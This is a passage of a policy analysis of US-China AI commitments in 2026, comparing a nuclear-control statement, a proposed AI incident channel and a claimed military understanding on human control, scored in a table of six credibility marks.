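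Beijing's response was mild. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, Global Times reported, but Xi met Trump three days later and did not cancel any of the announced AI work. China may have held back because it had too much else at stake, including a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

The US and Chinese armed forces have long kept in touch while competing. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers meet to discuss how to avoid collisions at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, at the same time as the presidents' summit, and reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters during the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

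This record supports the case for an incident channel, but it also shows that a channel can fail if one side chooses not to use it when tension is high. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that the maritime meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. A phone line already existed in February 2023, but the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

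The same could happen to an AI channel. Triolo thinks it could remain useful in tense periods, though he expects its durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could also agree not to suspend the channel over unrelated disputes. Breaking that promise would be easy to see, so by making it, each side would reveal a little about its intentions.

On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Such a command could keep people in charge of important decisions, so the plan does not contradict Bessent's military claim, but it makes the strictest version of that claim hard to believe. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would require the armed forces to preserve human judgement and accountability, but Congress has not passed them.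 Such a law would commit the United States far more firmly than a television interview, and Chinese officials could read it for themselves.

### The six marks

| Mark | Nuclear statement, 2024 | Incident channel, 2026 | Military claim, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low | Low | Very low or very high, depending on the version |
| Precision | Clear principle, "control" undefined | No definition of an incident | Three versions |
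| Response to acceptance | Both published it, little followed | Both published it, follow-up unclear | Only Washington has announced it |
| Checkability | Very weak | Good for whether someone answers, weak for unreported accidents | Very weak |
| Machinery | None | Dialogue led by trade officials, no named staff | None |
| Conduct | No sign of a breach, no binding text | No publicly known use | Both armed forces are pursuing faster systems |

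The nuclear statement scores badly on most of the criteria but is still fairly believable. Neither government would gain much by letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to lie about it. The low scores would matter more for a broader commitment, such as one to keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack. Using AI there might give one side a real advantage, so each would want some way to check on the other.

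The military claim has nearly the same scores but deserves much less trust. A country that let its weapons act without human approval could gain a large advantage in battle, and its rival would struggle to prove that it had done so. Until Beijing confirms the understanding in writing, the claim is better evidence of what the Trump administration wanted to announce than of what the two countries will do. Chinese confirmation would establish that an agreement existed, but both governments would still have to decide which of Bessent's three versions they had accepted.

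The incident channel is harder to score because most of it does not exist yet. It requires little sacrifice from either country, but that is not a serious objection, for the same reason that it was not one in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline within weeks of agreeing to it. The American and Chinese governments have had more than two months since September to set up theirs. Without revealing any models or giving up any chips, they could publish the names of the two offices responsible and the kinds of incident each must report, and their operators could exchange test messages every day.
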